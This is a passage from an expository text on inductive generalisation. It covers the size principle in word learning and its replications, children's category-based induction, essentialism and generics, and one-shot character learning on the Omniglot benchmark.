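Keeping track of which features accompany the word is not enough either. When a learner has heard three Dalmatians called "fep", the word has gone with spots every time, but also with barking and four legs. Xu and Tenenbaum argue that a learner who relies only on such correlations has no reason to favour the narrower meaning, "Dalmatian", over "dog".

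### The size principle

What makes people change their minds is that three Dalmatians in a row would be an odd coincidence if "fep" meant dogs. Suppose that someone picks examples at random from the things the word covers. If the class has 50 members, the chance of picking any particular one is 1/50. For *n* independent picks, the likelihood of a hypothesis *h* that contains all the examples is:

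P(examples | *h*) = (1 ÷ size of *h*)^*n*

If a candidate class *h* leaves out any of the examples, its likelihood is 0. Under the size principle, the smallest class that contains all the examples has the highest likelihood, and its advantage over larger classes grows with each new example.

In an invented example, a child knows of 500 animals, of which 50 are dogs and 10 are Dalmatians. The prior probability is highest for the basic level, which here is dogs.

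| Meaning of "fep" | Members | Prior | Posterior after one Dalmatian | Posterior after three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 10 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Dogs | 50 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Animals | 500 | 0.2 | 0.02 | Nearly 0 |

After one Dalmatian, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01, 0.7 × 1/50 = 0.014 and 0.2 × 1/500 = 0.0004. Dividing each product by their sum gives the posteriors. Because there are five times as many dogs as Dalmatians, each Dalmatian multiplies the odds of "Dalmatians" against "dogs" by 5. The odds are 1 to 7 at the start, 5 to 7 after one Dalmatian and 125 to 7 after three.

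The child can use the word without settling on one meaning. We find the probability that a terrier is a fep by adding up the posteriors of all the meanings that include terriers. This comes to 0.59 after one Dalmatian and 0.05 after three. If the three examples had been dogs of different breeds, they would have ruled out "Dalmatians", and the probability for a terrier would have been 1 because both remaining meanings include terriers. Averaging over meanings in this way explains why people generalise hesitantly from one example and more decisively from three.

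The size principle helps a learner only if the prior excludes most classes. If every possible set of animals were equally probable beforehand, the best hypothesis would always be the set that contains only the examples, and the child would never apply the word to anything new.

### A tree of possible meanings

To apply this to real objects, Xu and Tenenbaum needed a list of candidate meanings, with a size and a prior for each. They asked adults to rate the similarity of pairs of objects from 1 to 9. A standard clustering method then grouped the most similar objects and merged these groups into larger ones until all the objects belonged to a single tree. Dalmatians formed a small cluster inside the cluster of dogs, which lay inside the cluster of animals. Xu and Tenenbaum treated nearly every cluster as a possible meaning of a new word.

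Nobody knows how many dogs a person has in mind, so the model uses the average dissimilarity of a cluster's members in place of its size. The prior depends on how clearly a cluster stands apart from the next larger one. For example, the dogs with a lot of white on them formed a cluster that was barely distinct from the one above it, and its prior was proportional to 0.023, compared with 0.131 for all dogs. In one version of the model, the researchers also multiplied the priors of the three basic-level classes, "dog", "truck" and "pepper", by 10. They regard this as a belief about how people use words. As a claim about which classes have names, it would be false, since there are many more names for narrow classes than for basic-level ones.

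### The fep experiments

In the first experiment, 22 students at MIT and Stanford helped a puppet called Mr Frog, who spoke a different language, to find the things he wanted. They saw photographs of either one or three objects labelled with a new word, as in "Here are three feps", and then picked the other feps from 24 more photographs. The three examples could be three Dalmatians, three different sorts of dog or three different animals. Other trials used vegetables and vehicles, with green peppers and yellow trucks in place of Dalmatians.

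The second experiment tested 36 three- and four-year-olds with toys. Children who saw one example chose 31% of the toys that matched it only at the basic level, such as other breeds of dog. Those who saw three examples from the same narrow class chose 13%. But the children chose few toys overall, perhaps because picking freely from 24 was too demanding.

In the third experiment, an experimenter instead held up ten toys one by one and asked another 36 children whether each was a fep. She also named the single example three times, so children heard the word equally often whether they saw one object or three. The table shows how often adults in the first experiment and children in the third accepted each sort of object. It uses dogs as an example, but the figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

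| Examples | Adults: dogs of other breeds | Children: dogs of other breeds | Adults: other animals | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 40% | 9% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 75% | 4% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 88% | 87% | 62% |

Hearing "fep" three times for one terrier had a different effect from hearing it once for each of three terriers. This counts against the idea that children only track how often a word and a set of features occur together. The size principle predicts the difference, because one terrier named three times is only one draw from the class.

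Children were much less likely than adults to extend a word from one dog to all dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults' strong preference for the basic level may come from long experience of how people use words. Giving the basic level extra weight in the model raised its correlation with the adults' choices from 0.89 to 0.99, but did not improve its fit to the children's choices.

The researchers also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. Without the size principle, its generalisations from one example were uncertain and became no more definite after three. When it used only the most probable meaning instead of an average over possible meanings, its generalisations were all-or-none even after one example, unlike those of adults or children.

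The same reasoning can apply to classes that overlap without one containing the other. Sandeep Prasada and colleagues (2002) showed people an irregularly shaped object made of an unfamiliar material. Most preferred to call it "some blicket", as if the word named the material. When they saw several nearly identical objects, they preferred "a blicket", as if it named a sort of object. Xu and Tenenbaum explain the change by assuming that people distinguish more shapes than materials. Any one shape then picks out a smaller class than any one material, so examples of one material would be less likely to share a shape by chance than examples of one shape would be to share a material. They proposed this explanation after the results were known, so it illustrates their model but does not test it.

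### Who chose the examples?

The size principle makes sense only if the choice of examples depends on what the word means. The online chapter *Sampling assumptions* distinguishes strong sampling, in which a knowledgeable teacher picks things that the word covers, from weak sampling, in which someone picks objects without knowing what the word covers and then learns whether it applies to them. Under weak sampling, someone is just as likely to pick three Dalmatians if "fep" means dogs as if it means Dalmatians. The same holds for every class that contains them, so the posteriors in the calculation above would stay at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 however many Dalmatians turned up.

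In a companion study, also from 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people notice this difference, using simple computer-drawn objects. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three very similar objects and called each of them a fep. In the other, she pointed to only one and asked the child to find two more, promising a sticker if both were right. Children wanted the sticker, so they chose objects that looked very like the first, and the experimenter confirmed that these were feps too. Both groups had then seen three similar objects called feps. Children and adults generalised narrowly when the experimenter had chosen all three, and to the wider basic-level class when the learner had chosen two of them.

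Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated this study four times online and once in person. When they combined all five experiments, they found the same difference, but it was smaller than in the original.

Working out which things a category includes differs from projecting a property across it. Marie Curie could describe the crystals of all radium chloride from an unrepresentative sample, because where the ore came from made no difference to the crystals. But when we learn a word, how someone chose the examples is part of our evidence about where the class ends. A child whose neighbours keep only Dalmatians may hear "dog" hundreds of times without seeing any other breed. If the child treated these examples as random draws from everything the word covers, the size principle would make the child nearly certain that "dog" means only Dalmatians.

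### Does the effect depend on seeing the examples together?

Adults and children in the fep experiments could see all three examples at once. Spencer and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, suspected that this was the real cause of the narrower guesses. People who see three green peppers side by side can compare them and may notice a shared detail, such as a dark patch near the stem. Outside the laboratory, we usually see examples at different times.

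When their participants saw three examples from a narrow class side by side, they chose 11% of the basic-level matches, compared with 48% after a single example, which replicated the original finding. The result reversed when other participants saw the three examples one at a time, for a second each. They chose 53% after three examples and 31% after one. A third group saw six examples one at a time and chose 52%, which did not differ reliably from their 40% after one. These results were a serious problem for the size principle, because under it, on the invented numbers above, six Dalmatians should raise the odds of "Dalmatians" against "dogs" to more than 2,000 to 1.

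The experiments also differed in the order of their trials. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults started with the single examples, while everyone who saw examples one at a time in Spencer's experiments started with the sets of three or six. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 experiments with 50 people in each, varying the timing, the order and grouping of the trials, and whether the single example and the set of three had the same word. They replicated both sides' results. The table gives the size of the effect in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people generalised more narrowly from three examples than from one.

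| | Single examples first | Sets of three first |
|---|---|---|
| Examples shown together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Examples shown one at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

Of the four factors, only the order of the trials reliably predicted the size of the effect. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have just seen three green peppers treat the next single one as a fourth, and so generalise narrowly from it too. Spencer's supplementary experiments fit this explanation. When the examples appeared together but the sets of three came first, the gap between one example and three fell from 38 percentage points to 8 in one experiment and 4 in the other.

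A weakness of the explanation is that the order mattered just as much when the single pepper had a new name, even though a pepper called a "dax" should not count as a fourth "wug". Lewis and Frank reply that people may have paid little attention to the words because they didn't need to remember them.

Further evidence suggests that the effect does not require examples to appear together. In *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) compared different groups of people online, which avoids much of the problem of order, and found the effect whether the three examples appeared together or in sequence.

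The timing of examples may still have its own effect. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data using only each person's first block of trials. People generalised more narrowly from three examples than from one, and more narrowly when examples appeared together than when they appeared one at a time. The Bayesian model predicts only the first difference.

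Caplan proposes that learners build a meaning from the features of whatever is in view and keep it as long as later examples fit. When three Dalmatians appear side by side, their shared features stand out, so the learner forms a narrow meaning. When they appear in turn, the learner may guess "dog" from the first and keep that meaning because the other two also fit. This model closely matches Spencer's results, but it implies that three examples shown in turn should have much the same effect as one. Lewis and Frank found that three examples shown in turn strongly narrowed the meaning when the single examples came first.

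### Children who know more categories

Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, tested the model's prediction that the effect would be stronger in children who knew more categories. The model produced this pattern in simulations because a child who does not distinguish Labradors from other dogs cannot guess that "fep" means Labradors.

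They repeated the third fep experiment with 41 children and asked parents which of the toys' categories each child knew. The children who knew fewer categories accepted 26% of the basic-level matches after one example and none after three. The number of examples had no effect on those who knew more categories. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, where they put coloured tape on some of the toys to make it obvious that they were different objects. The pattern remained a problem for the model even when they replaced the adults' similarity judgements with children's.

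These results are suggestive but not decisive, because each comparison involved only about ten children per group, parents reported what the children knew, and the second experiment reused the single-example results from the first. Jenkins and colleagues propose that children's knowledge of how words are built could explain the pattern. English often names narrow classes with compounds such as "delivery truck", so a child who knows many of these may expect a short word like "fep" to name something broader.

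The effect also seems weaker when learners meet the examples in separate situations. Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell, in *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, found that adults then still favoured the basic level, even after five examples from the same narrow class. Wang and Trueswell (2019), in *Spotting Dalmatians*, found that children tended to take a new word to mean "dog" even when it had only referred to Dalmatians. Some of them learned the narrower meaning when the experimenters added "It's a kind of dog". Choe and Papafragou (2023), in *The acquisition of subordinate nouns as pragmatic inference*, accordingly treat learning words for narrow classes as inferring what the speaker means to convey.

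It is therefore well established that several similar examples can lead adults to a narrower meaning within a short task, even when they don't see all the examples at once. There is much less reason to think that children learn most of their words for narrow classes this way. A child may learn more about what "poodle" means from a parent's remark that a poodle is a kind of dog than from seeing several poodles weeks apart.

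### Where does the tree come from?

Much of the model's success comes from the tree. As Jenkins and colleagues point out, there are over 30,000 ways to choose a set from 15 toys, but the model includes only the 12 most likely ones. All the others start with a probability of zero, so no evidence can make them plausible. The model uses the size principle only to choose among a few sensible meanings that the researchers have already picked.

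The tree also depended partly on the behaviour it helped to explain. The adults who rated the objects had just finished the word task, and were told to use the same aspects of the objects that had mattered in their choices. This makes the close fit to their choices less impressive, although it does not explain why three examples had a different effect from one.

The class made up of dogs observed before Monday and cats observed later has no place in the tree, so it is not among the model's hypotheses. The size principle would not have excluded it, because if that class were about as large as the class of dogs, any number of dogs observed before Monday would support both equally. People do ignore such classes, but this is built into the model, not explained by it.

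Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge that the origin of the tree is an open question. They suggest that a learner could build one by grouping objects with similar features, and could discover that a tree is the right structure by comparing how well different structures predict those features. This adds another level to the approach to overhypotheses and has the same limitation, because the learner must already have a sense of which features matter. Caplan's model doesn't need a ready-made list of meanings, but it too starts with a set of features, which Caplan calls placeholders, and some of them stand out more than others.

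## Which categories do children and adults generalise from most readily?

A child who knows that a shark is a fish can infer, without being told, that it breathes like a tropical fish, even though it looks more like a dolphin. *Categories and induction in young children* (Gelman and Markman, 1986) used conflicts like this to test whether four-year-olds generalise by category or by appearance.

Each child saw 20 sets of three pictures. In one set, an experimenter called a tropical fish a "fish", a dolphin a "dolphin" and a shark a "fish", and the child repeated the names. The experimenter then said that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe while the dolphin pops above the water, and asked which of these the shark does. Adults had rated the similarity of pairs of pictures from 1 to 7. Lookalikes such as the shark and the dolphin averaged 5.49, compared with 2.46 for pairs from the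 same category.

The children gave the answer that fitted the category 68% of the time. Other children who saw only the third picture did no better than guessing, so the first group can't have known the answers already. Appearance still had some influence. When the experimenter changed the names to match the animals' looks, for example by calling the shark a dolphin, children gave the matching answer 88% of the time. College students who took a similar test with more technical facts based their answers on category 86% of the time.

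Gelman and Markman also tested properties that depend on size, shape or texture. For example, children heard that the tropical fish weighed 20 pounds and the dolphin 100, and had to guess the weight of the shark. On these questions, they went by category only 49% of the time. Four of the 20 children consistently went by appearance, but another four consistently went by category, even when that meant saying a large fish weighed the same as a small one. This suggests that at four, many children expect members of a kind to share hidden properties but are still learning which properties these are.

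### Does a shared name mark a kind?

The children knew which animals belonged together because the experimenter had given them the same name. Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher therefore proposed another explanation, in which young children add up the ways two things are alike and count a shared name as one more similarity. Their mathematical model reproduced Gelman and Markman's results without assuming that children think about kinds.

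Gelman and Markman had tried to rule out the possibility that children were relying on identical names by calling one animal a "rabbit" and the other a "bunny", or by using pairs such as "rose" and "flower". Children still went by category 63% of the time. But when other children only had to choose a coloured dot to put on the third picture, they matched it to the animal with the same name 57% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance. The difference between 63% and 57% is too small to show much.

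Kloos, Fisher and Sloutsky (2005), in *Dissociation between Categorization and Induction Early in Development*, taught sixteen four- and five-year-olds to tell apart two kinds of invented creature. Ziblets had more fingers than buttons and Flurps had fewer, whatever they looked like otherwise. The children sorted new creatures correctly 95% of the time. They then heard that one creature, which was not named, had a property such as thick blood, and chose which of two other unnamed creatures shared it. They chose the creature from the same category only 27% of the time, and otherwise chose the lookalike. Afterwards they could still sort the creatures with 82% accuracy, so they had not forgotten the rule.

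Susan Gelman and Sandra Waxman objected that these creatures were unsuitable for the test. In *What's beyond looks?*, Sloutsky, Kloos and Fisher (2007) questioned whether this criticism was principled or had been thought up after the results. The objection has some force either way. A rule about fingers and buttons gives a child little reason to think that Ziblets share a kind of blood, and an adult might also go by overall resemblance. The experiment shows that children who can sort things into a category don't necessarily generalise across it, but they might still do so if they took the category to be a real kind of animal.

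Using familiar animals and objects avoids this problem. In *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, Godwin and Fisher (2015) used detailed photographs of things that most preschool children can name, such as two differently coloured cats and a raccoon that looked like one of them. Without hearing any names, three-year-olds chose the member of the same category 45% of the time, four-year-olds 61% and five-year-olds 81%. In a second experiment with the same pictures, some children heard no names, some heard category names such as "dog", and some heard descriptions that the lookalikes shared, such as "the spotted one". The table shows how often they chose by category.

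| Age | No names | Category names | Shared descriptions of the lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 60% | 37% |
| 4 | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| 5 | 66% | 79% | 38% |

Descriptions drew children of every age towards the lookalike, as we would expect if words simply add to similarity. Another explanation is that a child who hears an adult call two animals "the spotted one" may reasonably think that spots are relevant to the question. The three-year-olds' results are also hard to interpret, because their score without names was 14 points higher than in the first experiment.

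*From similarity to conceptual* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change at a later age among children in China, using written characters instead of pictures. Many Chinese characters combine a part that hints at the sound with a part that hints at the category. The characters for pine, peach and cypress, for example, share a sign for plants. The researchers told children aged 5 to 10 that the thing named by one character might contain a newly discovered substance called "α", and asked which of four other things might contain it too. Five- and six-year-olds chose a character with the same sound part 55% of the time and one with the same category part and a related meaning 20% of the time. Among seven- and eight-year-olds, the figures were 41% and 34%. Even nine- and ten-year-olds preferred the sound part when they had no hint, but children of all ages used the category part more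 when the researchers coloured it red, and more again when they explained it. The task depends on learning to read, so we can't infer from it when children start to generalise by category from animals they can see.

Together, these experiments suggest that most five-year-olds can generalise by kind without an adult naming the kind. The evidence for three-year-olds is mixed. Names help children from about age four, but researchers have not shown whether they help by marking a kind, by making things seem more alike, or both.

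### The belief in a hidden cause

People may expect a shark and a tropical fish to be alike inside because they believe that members of a kind share a hidden nature, or essence, that causes their visible properties. In 1989 the psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony called this explanation "psychological essentialism". People can believe in an essence without knowing what it is, as when someone who has never heard of genes is sure that something inside tigers makes them grow stripes. If the essence also causes properties nobody has noticed yet, then what someone learns about one tiger is likely to be true of others.

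According to Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997), in *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala use the word *puksik'al* for both the heart of an animal and the essence of an animal or plant. Atran and colleagues argue that people everywhere presume that living things have such essences, possibly because the presumption is innate, and then try to find out what the essences do.

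Young children do not always classify things by their insides. The psychologist Frank Keil told children about an animal that looked exactly like a skunk but had a raccoon's heart and bones, raccoon parents and raccoon babies. The youngest said it was a skunk, and children were willing to go by what was inside only from about the age of seven. Gelman and Markman reply that children in Keil's task had to decide what makes something a raccoon, while children in their own task already knew the category and only had to use it. A child may believe that raccoons are alike inside without knowing that the inside is what makes them raccoons.

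Essentialism is the theory that people believe kinds have essences, and that belief can be false. It is roughly true of gold, but it fits animal species less well if they are clusters of properties, as Boyd argued. A child who wrongly believes that tigers have an essence will still be right to expect most tigers to have similar hearts.

The picture experiments are also weaker evidence for essentialism than they may seem. Children who had noticed that animals with the same name share many visible properties might expect them to share hidden ones too, without any belief about causes.

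### Animals, artefacts and arbitrary groups

If people generalise because they believe in essences, they should generalise more readily about natural kinds than about artefacts, the things people make. Gelman and Markman point out that there are sciences devoted to particular species, but it is doubtful that there could be a science of chairs or socks. Most of what chairs have in common follows from what people use them for, and a new chair has few hidden properties that other chairs share.

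Preschool children distinguish less between natural kinds and artefacts when they generalise. Gelman found no consistent distinction in 1984. Godwin and Fisher found no difference between animals and artefacts in their first experiment and a small one in their second, where children chose by category 59% of the time for animals and 53% for artefacts. Gelman and Markman suggest that children may begin by assuming that every named category is like a natural kind, and learn the exceptions later.

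*Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000), a review of 25 years of experiments, reports that two-year-olds generalised between things that shared a category name such as "bird" but not reliably between things that were both "wet". Wetness is a poor basis for generalising because it is temporary, and a wet dog and a wet towel have little else in common.

Infants seem to generalise from broad categories before narrow ones. In an experiment by Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough, infants watched someone give a toy dog a drink. The infants then gave drinks to other toy animals but not to vehicles. They were as willing to give one to a fish as to a rabbit, although a rabbit is much more like a dog.

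### How broad a class?

Someone who learns that red oaks can catch a disease might conclude that all oaks, all trees or all plants can catch it. In *Does rank have its privilege?*, Coley, Medin and Atran (1997) looked for the level at which people stop generalising confidently. They compared Itzaj elders, who know the plants and animals of their forest very well, with American students, who know little about nature.

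Folk biology, the way ordinary people classify living things, usually has several levels. Broad classes such as tree, bird and fish are called life forms. Below them are classes such as oak, robin and trout, which Atran and colleagues call generic species. These mostly have simple names, while narrower classes have compound ones, such as "red oak". The American students judged, for example, how likely it was that all fish had enzyme X if all trout had it. The Itzaj answered questions about an unfamiliar disease, such as whether all vultures could catch it if all black vultures could.

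Both groups generalised about as confidently to a generic species as to anything narrower, and much less confidently to a life form. They would readily generalise from red oaks to all oaks, but not from oaks to all trees. Atran and colleagues found the same drop in confidence among 12 Itzaj and 21 people raised in Michigan. Whether the conclusion went beyond a generic species accounted for 37% of the variation in the Itzaj answers and 20% in the Michigan ones. The starting point made little difference, so people generalised to all oaks about as confidently from one variety of red oak as from red oaks in general.

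The result for the Americans was surprising. When Eleanor Rosch and colleagues asked Berkeley students in the 1970s to list what they knew about various classes, the students knew a good deal about trees but could add little about oaks or maples. If people generalised best to the classes they know most about, American students should have generalised confidently to all trees. In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (1996), Coley, Medin and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing knowledge from expectation. The students expected oaks to have a lot in common, even though they did not know what.

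They may have got this expectation from language. Someone who knows that a red oak is a kind of oak, and an oak a kind of tree, can tell from the names which level is which without being able to recognise an oak. Atran and colleagues think that people can use names to work out where to apply the expectation, but that names cannot explain why people have it. They attribute the expectation to the presumption of essences. The experiments do not decide between these views, because the students had learned the names and might also have presumed the essences.

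*Knowledge, expectations, and inductive reasoning within conceptual hierarchies* (2004) measured both how many features adults could list for a class and how alike they believed its members to be. For living things, only believed similarity predicted how readily they generalised. For artefacts, both measures did. So people can readily generalise about classes of living things that they know almost nothing about.

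Experience does have some effect. The Michigan group were more confident than the Itzaj in conclusions about whole life forms. The Itzaj, who have tended forest trees for centuries, drew finer distinctions among trees and were less willing to generalise from one sort of papaya to all papayas.

### What makes one example persuasive?

Lance Rips began the experimental study of these inferences in 1975. He asked people to imagine that all the members of one species on an island had a new contagious disease, and to estimate how many members of other species had it. Heit's review picks out three regularities in arguments that start from a single case:

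- **Similarity.** People generalise more readily from rabbits to dogs than from rabbits to bears.
- **Typicality of the example.** A blue jay is a more typical bird than a goose, and people generalise more readily from blue jays. It makes no difference whether the species in the conclusion is typical.
- **Uniformity of the class in the conclusion.** People generalise more readily to a class they think varies little, as in the study of floridium and the Barratos.

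Typicality makes some inferences stronger in one direction than in the other. People find an inference from robins to geese more convincing than one from geese to robins, although the similarity is the same in both directions. In Susan Carey's experiments, young children reasoned in this way about people. They were more willing to conclude that dogs have a spleen because people do than that people have one because dogs do.

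These habits can lead to clear mistakes. In 1990, Daniel Osherson and colleagues told people that robins secrete uric acid crystals. People thought this was better evidence that all birds secrete them than that ostriches do. But if all birds secrete the crystals, ostriches must too, so the conclusion about all birds can't be more probable than the one about ostriches. People probably judged by similarity instead of probability, and saw robins as very like birds in general but very unlike ostriches.

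Which similarities matter depends on the property. Evan Heit and Joshua Rubinstein found in 1994 that people generalised a fact about anatomy to hawks more readily from chickens, which are also birds, than from tigers. When the fact was about behaviour, they generalised more readily from tigers, which hunt as hawks do. Experience helps people make this distinction. *Development of Conceptual Flexibility in Intuitive Biology* describes an earlier study in which six-year-olds in the countryside tended to generalise facts about insides to related species, and diseases to species that share a habitat. Children in cities and suburbs did not show this pattern until they were older. Similarly, the Itzaj were unusually ready to generalise a disease from one sort of fish to all fish, probably because they believe that water carries disease especially well.

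### The shape bias

In the examples so far, the children already knew the categories. When children have to work out what a new name covers, they often rely on shape. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds a small wooden object and called it a "dax". The children extended the name to objects of the same shape, even ones that were much larger or made of a different material. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias.

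Linda Smith and colleagues showed in 2002 that toddlers can learn a shape bias early. Children aged 17 months, who do not usually have a strong shape bias yet, played with objects from four invented categories once a week for seven weeks while an adult used the objects' names. The two objects in each category had the same shape but differed in features such as colour and material. Afterwards the children extended the names they had learned to other objects of the same shape. They also extended new names for new objects by shape, while children without the training did not. The trained children also learned names for objects faster outside the laboratory.

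The toddlers had apparently learned that things with the same name have the same shape, an overhypothesis like the one about bags of marbles. The groups were small, and the study shows only that children *can* acquire the bias from the names they hear, not that they usually do so. But this explanation is plausible, because many of the first nouns English-speaking children learn name solid objects with a characteristic shape.

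The shape bias helps with words such as "cup", "spoon", "key" and "chair". It is misleading for "milk" and "sand", which name substances that can take any shape, and for "toy" and "furniture", whose members have many shapes. Going by shape would also group dolphins with sharks. Children learn some of these limits early. Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke found in 1991 that two-year-olds extended a new name by shape when it named a solid object, but by material when it named something like hair gel.

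A shared noun can also lead children to look beyond shape. In *Distinct Labels Attenuate 15-Month-Olds' Attention to Shape in an Inductive Inference Task*, infants who heard the same noun for two objects expected them to share a hidden property even if their shapes were different. When the objects had different nouns, infants were less willing to generalise, even between objects that looked very similar. Children can therefore use shape to help decide what a name covers, and then use the name to help decide which things share hidden properties.

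### Generics and social groups

Adults often tell children about kinds in generics, such as "dogs bark" or "boys like football". Schiller notes in *Genericity and Inductive Inference* that someone who believes a generic will tend to expect the property in any member of the kind they meet. This makes generics a quick and easy way to pass on both knowledge and mistakes about a kind.

In 2010, Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman used invented animals to test how people interpret general statements about a kind. Some people learned what percentage of "lorches" had purple feathers and judged whether "Lorches have purple feathers" was true. Many accepted it even when the figure was only 10% or 30%. Others read the sentence and estimated the percentage themselves, and their estimates were close to 100%. A speaker who has seen a few purple lorches can therefore sincerely say "Lorches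 have purple feathers" and leave a listener believing that nearly all lorches do.

People were also readier to accept generics about dangerous properties. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie had argued that when a harm is striking enough, people accept a generic after only a few cases. For instance, people agree that sharks attack bathers, although hardly any sharks do. Leslie thinks this way of generalising is a basic habit of the mind. It is useful because trusting a dangerous shark can be fatal, whereas avoiding a harmless one only means missing a swim. This justifies being careful around sharks, but it isn't evidence that the next shark will attack. Leslie argues that the same habit makes people blame a whole ethnic or religious group for the violence of a few members.

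In 2012 Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek studied how such beliefs might spread. They showed four-year-olds and adults a picture book about Zarpies, an invented group of people who differed in sex, age and ethnicity so that nothing visible united them. Some participants heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard about individuals, as in "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Those who heard generics were more likely to think that Zarpies are born with their characteristics and that being a Zarpie explains what a person does. The researchers also led some parents to hold such beliefs about Zarpies, and these parents used more generics when talking about Zarpies with their children. Parents could therefore pass on an essentialist belief without stating it.

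Later results are mixed. Elena Hoicka and colleagues reported in 2021 that generics about Zarpies led adults, and to a lesser extent children, to expect more Zarpies to share a property, but did not make either group more essentialist. Words such as "most" and "many" had similar effects. In the same year, Rachel Leshin, Leslie and Rhodes published a larger online study of 204 children, in which generics did strengthen two essentialist beliefs, that a group's characteristics come from something inside its members and that people cannot change groups. The evidence that generics encourage people to generalise about a group is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reliably make people believe it has an essence.

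Nearly all these experiments measure how readily people generalise, not whether they are right. Nobody can say whether trout have enzyme X, because the researchers invented the enzyme so that people could not recall the answer. The students who expected all oaks to catch the same disease relied on a belief about living things that has often proved correct. Those who heard that Zarpies are scared of ladybugs may have had much the same reason to expect the next Zarpie to be scared, but nothing about Zarpies made it true.

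## How can a machine learn a new category from one or a few examples?

Someone who has seen a letter from an unfamiliar alphabet once can usually recognise it in another person's handwriting. Programming a machine to do this was hard because two people's versions of the same letter may share few pixels, while two different letters may share many. The machine needs some way to tell which differences matter, and it cannot get this from a single example.

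Researchers have mainly tried two approaches. A program can work out what process produced the example and check whether the same process could have produced other things. Or it can compare the example with other things, using a representation that a neural network learned from earlier categories.

### Working out how someone drew a character

In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, modelled the way people draw handwritten characters. They had collected a dataset called Omniglot, which contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets and records the pen's movements as well as the finished images. Their method, Bayesian Program Learning, treats each character as a small program for drawing it. It assumes that characters come about in four steps:

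1. **Strokes.** Choose how many strokes the character has. A stroke starts when the pen touches the paper and ends when it lifts.
2. **Parts of strokes.** Build each stroke from a library of simple movements, some of which are more likely than others to follow one another.
3. **Relations.** Decide where each stroke starts. It may start independently of the earlier strokes, or at the beginning, at the end or partway along one of them.
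4. **Drawing.** Carry out the movements with small random variations, resize or shift the whole character slightly, and put ink on the page.

The first three steps define a character, and the fourth produces one drawing of it. Repeating only the fourth step gives another example of the same character. In symbols, the probability of a character together with several drawings and their images is:

P(character) × P(drawing 1 | character) × P(image 1 | drawing 1) × P(drawing 2 | character) × P(image 2 | drawing 2) × …

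To learn a character from one image, the method has to run these steps backwards. If the image looks like a capital T, someone may have drawn a horizontal stroke and then a vertical one starting halfway along it, or a single stroke that went along the bar, doubled back to the middle and turned down. The method quickly proposes many such explanations and adjusts the most promising ones to fit the ink better. It scores each by how probable the movements are and how closely they reproduce the image, so the two simple strokes should score higher than the one that doubles back.

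The method then decides whether a second image shows the same character by taking the best few explanations of the first image and adjusting each to fit the second. It allows only as much variation as it predicts between two drawings of one character. If the first image shows a T, a T with a sloping bar would get a high score, but an L would get a low one because no small adjustment moves the join from the middle of a stroke to its end.

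The researchers built in the idea that characters consist of strokes. The method learned the rest, including which movements are common and how much people's drawings of the same character differ, from 30 alphabets that did not appear in the tests. Knowing how much the drawings differ is an overhypothesis, like knowing how much the marbles within a bag tend to vary.

In the main test, people and programs saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

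| Learner | Errors |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network, designed to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Ordinary image network, trained to name 964 other characters | 13.5% |
| Hierarchical deep model, a probabilistic network designed for one-shot learning | 34.8% |
| Direct measurement of how far apart the ink is in two images | 38.8% |

People may be better at this than the table suggests, because they answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. The method's error rate rose to 11.0% when its learned knowledge of how drawings vary was removed, and to 14.0% when it had to treat every character as a single stroke. The method also needed little experience. With only five alphabets to learn from, its error rate was 4.3% for one set of five and 4.0% for another, compared with 24.0% and 22.3% for the ordinary image network.

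Bayesian Program Learning could also produce new examples. Judges compared nine drawings of an unfamiliar character by people with nine by the program, and correctly identified the program's only 52% of the time. The program still did not capture things that people notice, such as symmetry, parallel lines and the fact that the crossbar on a 7 is optional.

This is good evidence that a learner who knows how examples are produced needs very few of them. But the method works only where somebody can describe that process in enough detail. Pen strokes are simple to describe, but nobody has a comparably short account of what makes a raccoon look as it does in a photograph.

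### What happened to Omniglot

Neural networks soon made fewer errors on Omniglot, though often on an easier task. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed three years of results and found that many researchers had taken the 20 characters from different alphabets. A Greek letter is usually easier to tell from a Korean one than from another Greek one. Researchers had also created extra characters for training by rotating existing ones by 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

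These changes greatly affected the error rate. A design called a prototypical network had an error rate of 4.0% with characters from different alphabets and extra training characters. When Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original task, its error rate was 13.7%. The rate was 6.0% with the extra characters and about 30% when the network had only five alphabets to learn from.

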